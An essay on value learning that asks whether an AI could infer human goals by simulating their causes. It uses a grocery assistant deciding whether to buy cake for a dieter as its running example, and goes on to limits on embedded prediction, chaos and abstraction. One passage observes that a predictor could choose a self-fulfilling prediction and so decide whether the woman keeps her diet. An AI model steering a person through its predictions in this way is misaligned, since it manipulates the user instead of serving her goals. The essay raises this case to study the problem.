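# Can an AI infer human goals by simulating their causes? The limits of simulation and the role of abstraction

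## The question and the terms it needs

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system find out what people want, instead of giving it a full specification in advance. What people want has causes. Natural selection shaped the human genome, genes guide the brain's growth, and the brain keeps learning throughout life from food, family, school and the rest of its environment. An AI might therefore infer human goals by modelling what produced them. Whether that could work depends on how much any machine can predict, what its predictions leave out, and what the word "goal" means.

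Suppose an AI assistant orders a woman's groceries, and she asks it to help her diet. She seems sincere, but most nights around eleven she eats a slice of cake. On Friday the assistant has to decide whether to include a cake in the week's order. Does she want the cake?

Her words give one answer and her habits the other, and neither is safe to follow. To learn why diets slip, van Alebeek, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, had 199 people set themselves a goal of eating less, or less of some particular food. For one or two weeks a phone app then prompted them four times a day to report whether they had kept to the goal, and why. They reported a lapse in about a fifth of entries. Just under half the participants blamed a craving at least once. But 18.75% gave, at least once, a reason that the coders filed as a deliberate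 exception; one person wrote of needing "a break from tracking". A grocery log would show the same slice of cake in both cases. (These are people's own accounts, written some hours after the fact, and someone who gave in may well prefer to call it a decision.)

### Why anyone would look to causes

Designers could try to write down in advance what the assistant should pursue. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of a paper on value learning by Nate Soares, gives the usual reason for distrusting this approach. A superintelligent machine would do what its program specifies, which might not match what its makers meant. DeepMind (2020) describes a second family of methods, in which the system learns the right reward function from examples of human behaviour or from human feedback. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and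 here the number represents how much the person wants that combination.

One such method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from what someone does and searches for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. It needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want, usually that they do so nearly optimally, with some random error. Under that assumption, the method infers that the woman in the kitchen at eleven o'clock prefers cake to her diet. An assistant that merely imitated her would buy the cake too. *What is ambitious value learning?* sets the higher aim of capturing what people care about, so that a system could serve it better than they manage to themselves.

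*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a case very close to the cake example. Alice, a simulated agent, sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and ends up eating there. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a closer donut shop, so an optimal chooser would not have taken this route whichever food she preferred. The researchers therefore added a flaw called hyperbolic discounting to their model of how agents choose. It makes rewards seem larger as they get near. For example, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Given three outings, two of which ended at the donut shop, the model put the probability that the agent preferred the cafe at 0.59. A model without the flaw inferred a preference for donuts from the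 same outings.

Modelling causes is attractive because adding information about how choices come about can reverse the answer, as it did here. But a probability of 0.59 only weakly supports a conclusion, and the researchers had to specify the flaw by hand. A machine that knew what makes people the way they are might find such flaws itself.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives another reason to examine what causes preferences. Economists can treat preferences as black boxes, but this doesn't help when circumstances change. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above the land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Someone who knew why landowners cared about their land could have worked out that this limit would do them little harm, but knowing only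 that they claimed everything above it would not have been enough.

The essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* presents the boldest version of the hope. It defines human values as people's evolved adaptations about outcomes, and proposes that AI systems start from evolutionary psychology when studying them. A theory of why people value things should include a theory of errors, which explains when people are wrong about what they value, and late-night cake looks like a case it should cover. The essay concedes that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible just-so hypotheses.

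### From natural selection to a slice of cake

The causal chain runs from natural selection to the genome, then to the brain, and then, through a lifetime of learning, to behaviour. Researchers know something about every link in the case of sweet food.

Sugar is a quick and safe source of energy. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues, 2025) notes that most newborn mammals, including humans, prefer sweetness. The common explanation is that this preference draws them to breast milk and fruit. Genes also account for some of the differences between people. Earlier studies it cites attribute 41–49% of the variation in liking for a strong sugar solution to genes, and 27% for a weaker one. These figures describe differences within the groups studied and don't explain how genes produce a taste for sugar in any person.

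Part of the answer may be simple wiring. A taste receptor sits in a predictable place, so genes can connect it to a reward signal. Alex Turner's essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes cannot do the same for concepts a person learns, such as death or family, because nothing fixes in advance where in the brain those concepts will form. Several commenters on the essay disagree. If Turner is right, evolution could give the woman a sweet tooth more or less directly, but she had to learn what a diet is and learn to care about it.

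Brain research may also help explain why she eats cake after a full dinner. Minère, Wilhelms and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamic opioids from POMC satiety neurons switch on sugar appetite*, found that the neurons that signal fullness in mice also switch on an appetite for sugar. According to Max Planck Neuroscience's *Dessert stomach emerges in the brain*, when a full mouse eats sugar, these cells release both satiety signals and β-endorphin, one of the body's own opiates, which acts on other nerve cells and triggers a feeling of reward. Blocking that pathway stopped full mice from eating the extra sugar but had no effect on hungry mice. The researchers also scanned the brains of human volunteers as they received a sugar solution through a tube, and the same region reacted. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the circuit drives people to eat dessert.

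Her past diet may also matter, though it is unclear how much. *A short-term, high-caloric diet has prolonged effects on brain insulin action* cites an earlier finding that eating sweet and fatty snacks daily for eight weeks raised brain responses to food and lowered the preference for low-fat food. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* describes a six-month randomised trial in which people ate diets with little, ordinary or much sweet food, yet all three groups chose similar proportions of sweet food at test breakfasts. The snacks in the earlier study were fatty as well as sweet, so the two results need not conflict.

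The last causes are the circumstances of the evening itself. Dieters in the study by van Alebeek and colleagues blamed their lapses on hunger, stress, company and sweets within reach, but no single kind of reason came up for even half of them, so a model of people in general would be of little use for understanding this particular woman.

### What "goal" can mean

Biologists have long distinguished between two kinds of causes of behaviour. *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* explains that Ernst Mayr separated a behaviour's proximate causes, the mechanisms that control it here and now, from its ultimate causes, which concern what it did for survival and reproduction. Someone who asks what the cake is "for" may be asking about either kind of cause.

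The evolved function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, Al-Shawaf, Lewis and Acevedo (2026) give the hypothesised function of hunger as getting and eating food to keep the body in balance and promote survival. The function of a sweet tooth is presumably to secure energy when it is scarce. That is still its function when the woman has a full freezer and the sweet tooth does her no good.

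Motivation is what moves a person to act, whatever it evolved for. At eleven at night, she acts because she wants something sweet, and maybe because she is tired. She isn't preparing for a famine or trying to leave more descendants. Sotala's explanation is that organisms cannot observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, so selection favoured internal rewards for the kinds of things that had raised fitness in the past. Motivation also has separate parts. Wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, and an intervention can suppress either one without the other, so she might crave a cake that she hardly enjoys.

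An endorsed goal is one a person would stand by after informed reflection. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and Sotala mentions a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. If the woman would stand by her diet on reflection, the diet is her endorsed goal, even though cake is what moves her. If tonight's slice is a deliberate exception, she may endorse that too. Stating a goal doesn't make it an endorsed one. She may have taken up the diet to please somebody, and might drop it once she thought it over.

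### Ways of predicting her

A predictor is any person or machine that forms expectations about what will happen. A sister who keeps ice cream out of the house because she expects her sibling to eat it is a predictor. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Assisted App for Improving Eating Behaviors* describes another, a smartphone app called OnTrack that uses machine learning on its users' repeated reports to predict dietary lapses.

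Simulation means predicting a system by computing its states step by step from a model of its parts. For the woman, those parts might be her neurons or even her molecules. An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what a given prediction needs. For example, "She eats cake when she is tired and there is cake in the house" leaves out every neuron but may predict her behavior on Thursday night quite well.

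OnTrack does not need to infer what its users want, because they have already signed up to lose weight. It can therefore treat eating off plan as a lapse and recommend ways to prevent it. The grocery assistant cannot assume a goal in this way if the woman's goal is what it needs to find out.

### The argument in five premises

The hope that a model of causes could settle her case rests on an argument:

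1. Human goals have causes.
2. A predictor can model those causes well enough.
3. Such a model predicts what people do.
4. Accurate prediction of what people do reveals their goals.
5. The goals revealed in this way are the ones an AI should serve.

Hardly anyone denies that goals have causes. The closest objection is that the word "goals" may not refer to anything definite. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, grants that researchers in cognitive science might one day discover what a person really wants, but he thinks they are much more likely to find that the question was never well defined.

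Modelling the causes of human goals well enough to infer the goals is difficult. Laplace's imagined predictor, which computes the whole future from the state of every particle, could do it, but a machine that is part of the world faces logical limits that Laplace's does not. There are also biological obstacles. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) rejects the picture of the genome as a blueprint or an algorithm, which suggests that it would be hard to read a person's wants from their DNA. A comment on *The heritability of human values* makes a similar point by comparing the roughly 25,000 human genes with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Its writer guesses that the reward circuitry fixed by genes would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, and an adult's likes and desires millions or billions.

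The claim about predicting behaviour is the least disputed. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to make it possible to predict fairly well what people do, and he gives this as a reason to worry about what prediction would leave unsolved.

Most of the objections concern the step from predicting behaviour to inferring goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not separate what an agent wants from how well the agent pursues it, and that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem. The inference also needs what they call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as rational or wanted that observation cannot supply. Christiano, too, holds that even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation would leave the problem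 far from solved. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still finding out what they like. If a predictor can assume only that the average gap between the person's choices and the best ones shrinks over time, it can learn which option is best for that person, but no method guarantees that it will learn how much the person values each of the others.

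John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* raises a different objection. A model of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but its owner still wouldn't know where to find them. Wentworth is still the most hopeful of these critics, and gives roughly a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will come to represent human values in some simple, findable form. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour.

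*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* mostly favors having an AI serve people's evolved goals. It is less definite about the love of sugar and fat that ends in diabetes and heart disease, a case much like the cake. There it falls back on extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. One commenter on the essay calls human value "a problem not a solution", objecting that human values conflict with one another and include ambition and the urge to dominate, so an AI that copied them would not be safe.

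## Why nothing inside the world can predict all of it

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at a single moment. Laplace concludes that for this intellect "nothing would be uncertain", in the translation quoted in the blog post *Laplace's Demon* (2014). If the intellect were also vast enough to do the calculations, it could answer the question about the cake by working out where each of the woman's atoms will be at eleven o'clock.

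Laplace assumed that the world is deterministic, meaning that its state at one time and the laws of nature together fix its state at every later time. Quantum mechanics may make that assumption false, but the arguments below work even if the world is deterministic. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish two kinds of predictability. External predictability means that an observer outside the universe who knew its laws and its exact state at one time could work out everything that happens in it. Embedded predictability means that some part of the universe, such as a person or a computer, could do the same. They hold that determinism implies external but not embedded predictability.

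An AI is an embedded predictor, meaning that it is part of the world it predicts. Any prediction it makes about the woman is also an event in her world. The prediction might appear as a message on her phone or lead to a package being delivered to her door, and she may react to it.

### A prediction that defeats itself

Suppose the grocery assistant has to write down at six in the evening whether she will eat cake at eleven. It writes 1 for yes and 0 for no. Call the number it writes P, and let A be 1 if she eats the cake and 0 if she doesn't. The assistant succeeds if

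P = A.

Now add two conditions. She sees the number before eleven, which Rummens and Cuypers call the revelation condition. She is also contrary, so whenever she learns of a prediction about herself, she does the opposite. Together these give

A = not-P.

Substituting this into the assistant's task turns it into

P = not-P,

which no number satisfies. If the assistant writes 1, she leaves the cake alone, and if it writes 0, she eats it.

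This limit on prediction doesn't depend on free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that takes in a prediction of whether it will flash its red or green light, then flashes the other one. A few lines of deterministic code would do the same.

The assistant couldn't write a correct prediction even if it knew every detail of the woman and of itself, including that it writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. It would then know that it would write 0 and that she would eat the cake. But it couldn't report this by writing 1, because then she wouldn't eat it. An observer outside the universe can record the right answer, because nothing inside the universe reacts to the record.

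Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws of nature and the initial state of the universe give one equation that fixes P and another that fixes A. The outside observer makes a separate prediction, P*, and sets it equal to A, so there are three equations for three unknowns. For the embedded predictor, P = A is a third equation with only two unknowns, both already fixed by the first two equations. P = A may still hold, but determinism doesn't guarantee it.

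Speed doesn't help much either. The assistant could work out her reaction to its prediction, revise the prediction, work out her reaction to the revision, and so on, to try to get one step further than she does. Rummens and Cuypers reply that this would work only if the assistant waited until she had no time left to react, which hardly counts as predicting. If it has to write the number down at six, and she then has five hours to read it and change her mind, its speed makes no difference.

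*Laplace's Demon* discusses Josef Rukavicka's one-page version of the argument. A person asks a predicting machine whether they will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, then does whichever it didn't name. The post objects that predicting tomorrow might take the machine longer than a day, but a machine that answers too late hasn't predicted anything. It also objects that the person might not really be free to do the other thing, but Ismael's box needs no freedom. One of the post's readers complains, more fairly, that Rukavicka's argument only rules out infallible predictions announced publicly on demand.

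For simple choices, revealing a prediction seems to defeat it less often than Rummens and Cuypers suggest. They think that when an action depends on a prediction of it, usually no prediction will match the resulting action. But the woman's choice can relate to what the assistant writes in only four ways: she eats the cake regardless, refuses it regardless, does what the assistant predicts, or does the opposite. Only the last makes a correct prediction impossible, though one such case is enough to show that an embedded predictor can't be right about everything.

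### What a predictor inside the world cannot know

The argument so far assumes that the predictor has all the information it needs. Ismael argues that it could never have enough to calculate the future with certainty, even in a deterministic world.

In a universe that follows Newton's physics, a list of past events, however long, is not enough by itself to determine what happens a moment from now. The laws also allow a universe that contains every event on the list and one more thing, such as a passing mass whose pull changes the outcome. To derive the future, you also need to know that the list is complete. Someone inside the universe could collect facts forever without learning that nothing is missing.

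Special relativity makes the gap easier to see. No influence travels faster than light, so only events within a limited region of space and time, called the past light cone, can affect something. The past light cone of eleven o'clock tonight is larger than that of six o'clock. Light travels about 5.4 billion kilometres in those five hours, farther than the distance to Neptune. A signal from an event at six anywhere within that range could arrive by eleven, but the assistant can't have heard of the event when it writes down its number at six. The same is true of a forecast one second ahead, for events within about 300,000 kilometres.

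Observers who move differently disagree about whether such distant events happen before or after six o'clock here, and under relativity no observer's answer is more correct than another's. Ismael therefore concludes that information about the total state of the world is in effect information from the future, so lacking it is more than ignorance of things that have already happened.

Almost none of this matters for the cake. Almost nothing near Neptune will change what a woman does in her kitchen tonight, so a predictor can make a very good forecast without proof that its list is complete. Ismael's argument rules out the certainty that Laplace's intellect had, but not high probabilities.

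It also can't fully explain the paradox, as Ismael recognises. The light box is easy to predict when somebody else supplies the input. But when your own prediction is the input, every route from the past to the box's output passes through what you are about to say. You would have to predict your own prediction, and doing so would give you a reason to change it.

### Defying a prediction nobody has announced

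Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), which began much of this debate, claimed that even keeping a prediction secret may not stop someone from defying it. Suppose the woman knows what data the assistant has about her and has a computer powerful enough to repeat its calculation. She can then work out the prediction herself and do the opposite. Scriven thought this a more serious limit than the familiar one on announced forecasts: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

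In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the assistant and the woman can both finish their calculations. To predict what she will do, the assistant has to work out her calculation about it. To work out what it will predict, she has to work out its calculation about her. If each needs more computing power than the other has, they can't both finish. If only the assistant finishes, it predicts her correctly. If it doesn't finish, it has to guess, and its failure shows only that it needed more computing power.

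Lewis and Richardson also considered a woman who can calculate for as long as she needs. They replied that if the assistant could do the same, either both would finish, which brings back the premise they reject, or neither would ever stop. They didn't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

This is a good objection to Scriven, who wanted a person whom no possible predictor could predict. It doesn't show that Laplace's intellect could exist inside the world, because Lewis and Richardson concede in a note that for any possible predictor there is some possible person it can't predict. It also doesn't affect the version in which the prediction is announced, because a woman who can read the number doesn't have to calculate it.

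Rummens and Cuypers point out that in a deterministic world, complete information implies what the contrary person will do, and an outside observer could derive it. A predictor inside the world, however, physically cannot derive her action and then produce the answer where she can access it. Scriven was therefore wrong to conclude further that the available information implies either a false prediction about her or nothing at all, and the paradox gives no evidence against determinism.

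A similar argument in computer science makes the result look less mysterious. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If there were such a program, someone could write a second one that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The philosopher Victor Gijsbers has argued that this similarity matters for solving the paradox of predictability. Computer scientists accept Turing's result as a theorem about what programs can do, and one can accept in the same way that no machine can always tell the contrary woman what she will do and always be right, however orderly the world is.

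### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert proved a more general result, which doesn't require a contrary person or even a forecast. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) defines an "inference device" as anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, such as a scientist with a weather computer, a telescope or a recording. He represents the device mathematically with only two functions. For each possible complete history of the universe, one function gives the device's setup, including the question, and the other gives its answer.

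A device "infers" a fact if, for each value the fact could have, some way of setting up the device guarantees that it correctly answers whether the fact has that value. For example, a forecaster infers whether the sky will be cloudy at noon if the right preparation guarantees a correct answer in every possible history where the forecaster prepares that way.

The theorem is that for every device there is some fact it can't infer. The proof is to ask the device whether its answer to this same question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer wasn't "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no".

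*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) turns what may look like a trick with words into a question about the physical future. In some possible states of the universe at eleven in the morning, Laplace is thinking "yes". The laws of physics carry each of these states forward to a state at noon, and those noon states form a set. Some time before eleven, Laplace is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside this set, and his answer is whatever he is thinking at eleven. If he is thinking "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if he is thinking "no", it will be outside, so his answer is wrong either way.

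The proof holds for any amount of computing power and does not depend on chaos or quantum uncertainty. It would hold even if someone had typed the correct answer into Laplace's computer beforehand, because Laplace would still have to read the answer and come to a conclusion. Adding a second predictor to cover what the first misses would not help, because the two together form a larger device that also has something it cannot predict.

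A second theorem shows that two predictors can't both infer each other's answers if each can be set up in any way, regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose someone asks the grocery assistant whether the woman will answer "yes" to her own question, and asks her whether the assistant will answer "no". If the assistant answers "yes" and is right, she answers "yes". But if she is also right, the assistant answered "no", which is a contradiction. Starting from "no" also leads to a contradiction, so at least one of them must be wrong.

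These limits probably don't matter much to someone who only wants to know about cake. Wolpert remarks in the earlier paper that they are often irrelevant, because people usually care about particular questions and don't need one device to answer them all. He also proves that for any single fact there is some device that infers it. But his definition counts a device as inferring a fact even if it gets the right answer by accident, and the proof doesn't show how to build one. Failing to infer something may mean only that the device isn't guaranteed to be right, so a forecaster who is right 99 times out of 100 doesn't infer the weather in Wolpert's sense.

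### How quickly small errors grow

Measurement errors limit an actual predictor long before these logical limits do. Unlike Laplace's intellect, which knows every position exactly, an embedded predictor has to measure positions with instruments and store them in a finite memory. Rummens and Cuypers note that storing even one irrational number exactly would take infinitely many digits.

In many systems a small error stays small, which is why astronomers can say where Jupiter will be next year. In a chaotic system it grows exponentially. If the error at the start is δ, then after a time t it is about

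δ · e^(t/τ),

where e is roughly 2.72 and τ is the time in which the error grows by that factor. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the horizon of the forecast:

t = τ ln(Δ/δ).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the instruments' accuracy, so even large improvements in accuracy extend it modestly. If errors in temperature grow by a factor of e every day and a forecaster can tolerate an error of one degree, thermometers accurate to a tenth of a degree give a horizon of ln 10, or about 2.3 days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate give about 9.2 days. The improvement adds ln 1000, or about 6.9 days, and the next thousandfold improvement would add only another 6.9.

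The formula applies while the error is small, and it concerns the exact state of the system. We can often make less detailed predictions about the same system much further ahead. Nobody can predict today whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next July, but we can safely predict that July in London will be warmer than January.

### One extra spike in a rat's brain

Whether chaos would spoil a simulation of a person depends partly on how brains respond to tiny disturbances. Nerve cells signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied the effect of one extra spike in the part of a living rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. The extra spike produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons its cell connects to, and it detectably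 raised the firing rate of the surrounding network.

If each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, the next round would add 28 × 28, or 784. This growth can't go on for long, or any stray spike would set off a seizure, but it shows how fast a simulation could go wrong in its details. A program that simulated the woman's brain spike by spike, and misplaced one at six o'clock, might soon misplace many others.

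London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes the voltage across a neuron's membrane vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus, which they call pure noise that carries no information. They reasoned that to work reliably despite this noise, a brain must either rely on how often neurons fire, which they call a rate code, or generate very large and fast voltage changes that stand out from the noise. Such changes were very rare in their recordings, so they concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code.

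This is bad news for anyone who wants to predict every spike and rather good news for anyone who wants to predict a person. If firing rates do the work, a model could get most individual spikes wrong and still get the decision right. (Whether anyone could build such a model of a human brain is a separate problem.)

At least some of what looks like noise in the cortex, though, may come from experimenters not knowing exactly what the animal is doing. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from one layer of the same cortical region in mice that were actively moving their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came within millisecond-scale windows after the whiskers touched something. The responses varied less from touch to touch than they would have if spikes had occurred at random around an average rate,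 and the variation was often as low as theoretically possible.

An amplified spike isn't necessarily noise. *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* (2023) cites findings that one spike can trigger reliable sequences of further spikes in human and turtle cortex, and that stimulating one cell in a rat or mouse can sometimes affect its behaviour. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (2026) reports that adding spikes to a single neuron in awake mice quickly set off widespread activity around it. The researchers could still decode where the disturbance had begun, despite large fluctuations in the rest of the network. If brains use single spikes this way, a model that keeps only average firing rates will sometimes leave out something that matters.

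None of this gives a value of τ for human choices, and there may be no single value. A woman who eats cake most nights will probably eat it tonight whether or not one neuron fires an extra time. But on an evening when she is almost evenly undecided, a very small difference might change her choice. Her choice that evening would be a poor test of a predictor and weak evidence of which option she cares about more.

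### What people do with predictions about themselves

None of these limits applies to a secret, approximate prediction of one person's behaviour or goals. It doesn't have to cover the whole world or be guaranteed correct, and she can't react to a prediction she doesn't know about. Scriven himself acknowledged that a predictor can succeed if it has information that the other person doesn't know it has.

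Keeping a prediction secret while using it is harder. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who reads a driver's record and immediately turns down the application. The driver can tell from this that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully. Similarly, if the woman finds a cake in her grocery delivery, she learns what the assistant expected of her. Scriven advised predictors to save covert information until there is a great deal to gain, since using it once reveals it, but an assistant that shops every week can't do this.

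People usually need a reason beyond contrariness to defy a prediction. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the predictions they learn about, and reject one when they have such a reason. Someone who hears that a neighbour expects them to help with a shed tomorrow may simply go and help, but might refuse after finding out that the neighbour made the prediction to manipulate them.

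Reactions also matter when a forecast concerns many people at once. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact and correct election forecast by allowing in advance for how voters will respond to it. This works if the response changes smoothly with the published figure, because then at least one figure will match the result that follows its publication. Scriven replied that the response may jump at 50%. Suppose 54% of voters would choose a candidate if there were no poll, but 6% of the electorate will desert her if a poll shows her winning. She then gets 48% if the published figure is above 50% and 54% if it is 50% or less, so no published figure can be right. If only 3% would desert her, the pollster could publish 51% and be right.

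A different problem arises when a person tends to go along with predictions. Suppose the woman will eat cake if the assistant tells her it expects her to, and will keep to her diet if it tells her it expects that. Ismael notes that a predictor in this position can pick the prediction whose effects it prefers, because either one would come true. An assistant that aimed only at accuracy would have no reason to favor either prediction, since its record would be the same with both, but its choice would still decide whether she kept to her diet.

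Telling the woman a prediction may change her goals as well as her behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers imagine someone who learns that a biological or social mechanism lies behind their choices, and who then reconsiders whether their preferences are really their own. If an AI traced the woman's late-night appetite to a circuit in her brain and told her so, it might give her a reason to disown that appetite. She might equally decide that she likes cake and that learning about the circuit doesn't change that.

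## What abstraction is and why limited predictors need it

A predictor that can't compute a whole system can often still make good predictions about it from a few well-chosen facts. For example, knowing how the Earth tilts towards the sun is enough to forecast that July in London will be warmer than January.

Write X for everything a predictor could record about a system, Y for what it wants to predict, and F(X) for a summary of the record. The summary loses nothing that matters for the prediction if

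P(Y | F(X)) = P(Y | X).

The equation means that someone who has only the summary should give Y the same probability as someone who has the whole record. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, a concept that the notes *Sufficient Statistics* trace to R. A. Fisher in the 1920s. An abstraction is a summary that drops most of X and still satisfies the equation, exactly or nearly. Because the equation includes Y, a summary is an abstraction only relative to a particular prediction. The complete record also satisfies the equation, as *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* points out, but it compresses nothing.

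### A thousand coin flips

Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times and wants to predict the next flip. Before flipping it, they considered every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" equally likely. Recording the flips in order, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, takes 1,000 bits. The number of heads is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so recording it takes log₂ 1001 bits, or just under 10.

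The count predicts future flips exactly as well as the full record. If the coin lands heads with probability p, then any particular sequence with k heads has the probability

pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

whatever order the heads come in. The order therefore can't favour one bias over another. After k heads, the probability that the next flip lands heads is (k + 1)/1002, so 700 heads give about 0.70. About 99% of the record has gone, at no cost to the forecast.

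The count is a poor summary for other questions, such as whether the 412th flip came up heads. Its usefulness also depends on the assumption that the flips don't influence one another. If the coin tended to repeat itself, the last flip would matter as well as the total.

Such neat compression is also rare. *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) describes the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, by which, roughly, useful sufficient summaries exist only for probability distributions in the exponential families. Statisticians routinely work with much richer distributions, so most abstractions lose some accuracy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the interesting patterns were those that make a predictor much simpler and only slightly less accurate. Treating a person as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is meant to offer this trade-off.

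### Summaries for things with a memory

People are more like processes in which the past affects what comes next than like coins. Suppose the woman with the diet never eats cake two nights in a row, and after a night without cake she eats it with probability one half. In the long run she eats cake on one night in three. A grocery assistant that kept only this frequency would give a probability of one third every evening. One that remembered only last night would do better, because it would give zero after a night with cake and one half after a night without. Earlier entries in her diary would not improve its predictions.

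The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young turned this idea into a general method by sorting all possible pasts into groups called causal states. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) states that two pasts belong to the same causal state if and only if they lead to the same prediction about the future. The woman's diary has two causal states, "cake last night" and "no cake last night".

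Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states predict as well as the complete past, and that no equally good summary needs less memory. If a rival summary lumps together two pasts that lead to different probabilities for the future, it has to average over them, which makes its predictions worse. A rival that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore split them, but it can't combine pasts from different ones. Splitting them takes more memory without improving any forecast, so a rival that predicts equally well and uses no more memory must group pasts the same way the causal states do, except for pasts that have no chance of occurring.

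They measure memory by the average uncertainty about which state the process is in:

C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of time the process spends in state i. For the woman who never eats cake twice running, C is about 0.92 bits. If she ate cake every Friday and on no other night, her diary would have seven states, one for each day of the week, and C would be log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Flips of a coin whose bias you already know have a single state and a C of zero, because nothing about the past helps.

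Finding out which state applies can take time. An observer who knows the Friday rule but has lost track of the days may have to watch for most of a week before she sees the next cake and can tell what day it is.

This gives one reason to expect different predictors to agree. Any two that forecast as well as possible with as little memory as possible have to draw the same distinctions. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* puts this strongly, calling any other optimal predictor a disguised version of the causal states. But the result holds only for predictors of the whole future. As Shalizi and Crutchfield note, someone who only needs to predict the near future can merge states that differ only later on. A predictor used only to tell whether tomorrow is a cake day can reduce the seven states of the Friday diary to two, which takes about 0.6 bits of memory instead of 2.8, though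 it would have to check the calendar again the next day.

The theory also leaves out the computation needed to make a forecast. It measures how much a predictor has to remember, and two predictors with the same memory may differ greatly in how fast they compute.

### Systems with no short cut

Some systems may be impossible to predict with a quick calculation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its state after a million steps takes about as much computation as running all million steps. He suggested that such processes are common in nature, and that this is why complex systems are so hard to understand. If people are computationally irreducible, predicting a person's life exactly would take at least as much computation as the life itself.

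Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. Each cell's colour at the next step depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some rules produce patterns that soon settle down, while others produce patterns that look random.

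Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, objected that Wolfram's pessimism assumes people want to know every detail. They asked whether a coarser description of an automaton could follow a simple rule of its own. To find out, they grouped the cells into blocks of N and gave each block a single coarse colour. They then looked for a second automaton that predicts the coarse colours without using the cells. Their test was strict:

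P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a)).

Here a is any starting row, f is the original rule, P is the summary that turns blocks into coarse cells, and g is the coarse rule. Running the original rule for N steps and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule for one step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules and succeeded with 240. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus the versions of these with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. The researchers suspected that they had simply run out of computing power, since the number of possible summaries grows very fast with block size.

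Rule 146 is one example of a success. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The result looks random. Suppose we group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three cells are black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are also black. Solid black regions shrink steadily from their edges until they vanish, at a time that is easy to predict. The summary loses every structure less than three cells wide, which includes nearly everything that made rule 146 look complicated.

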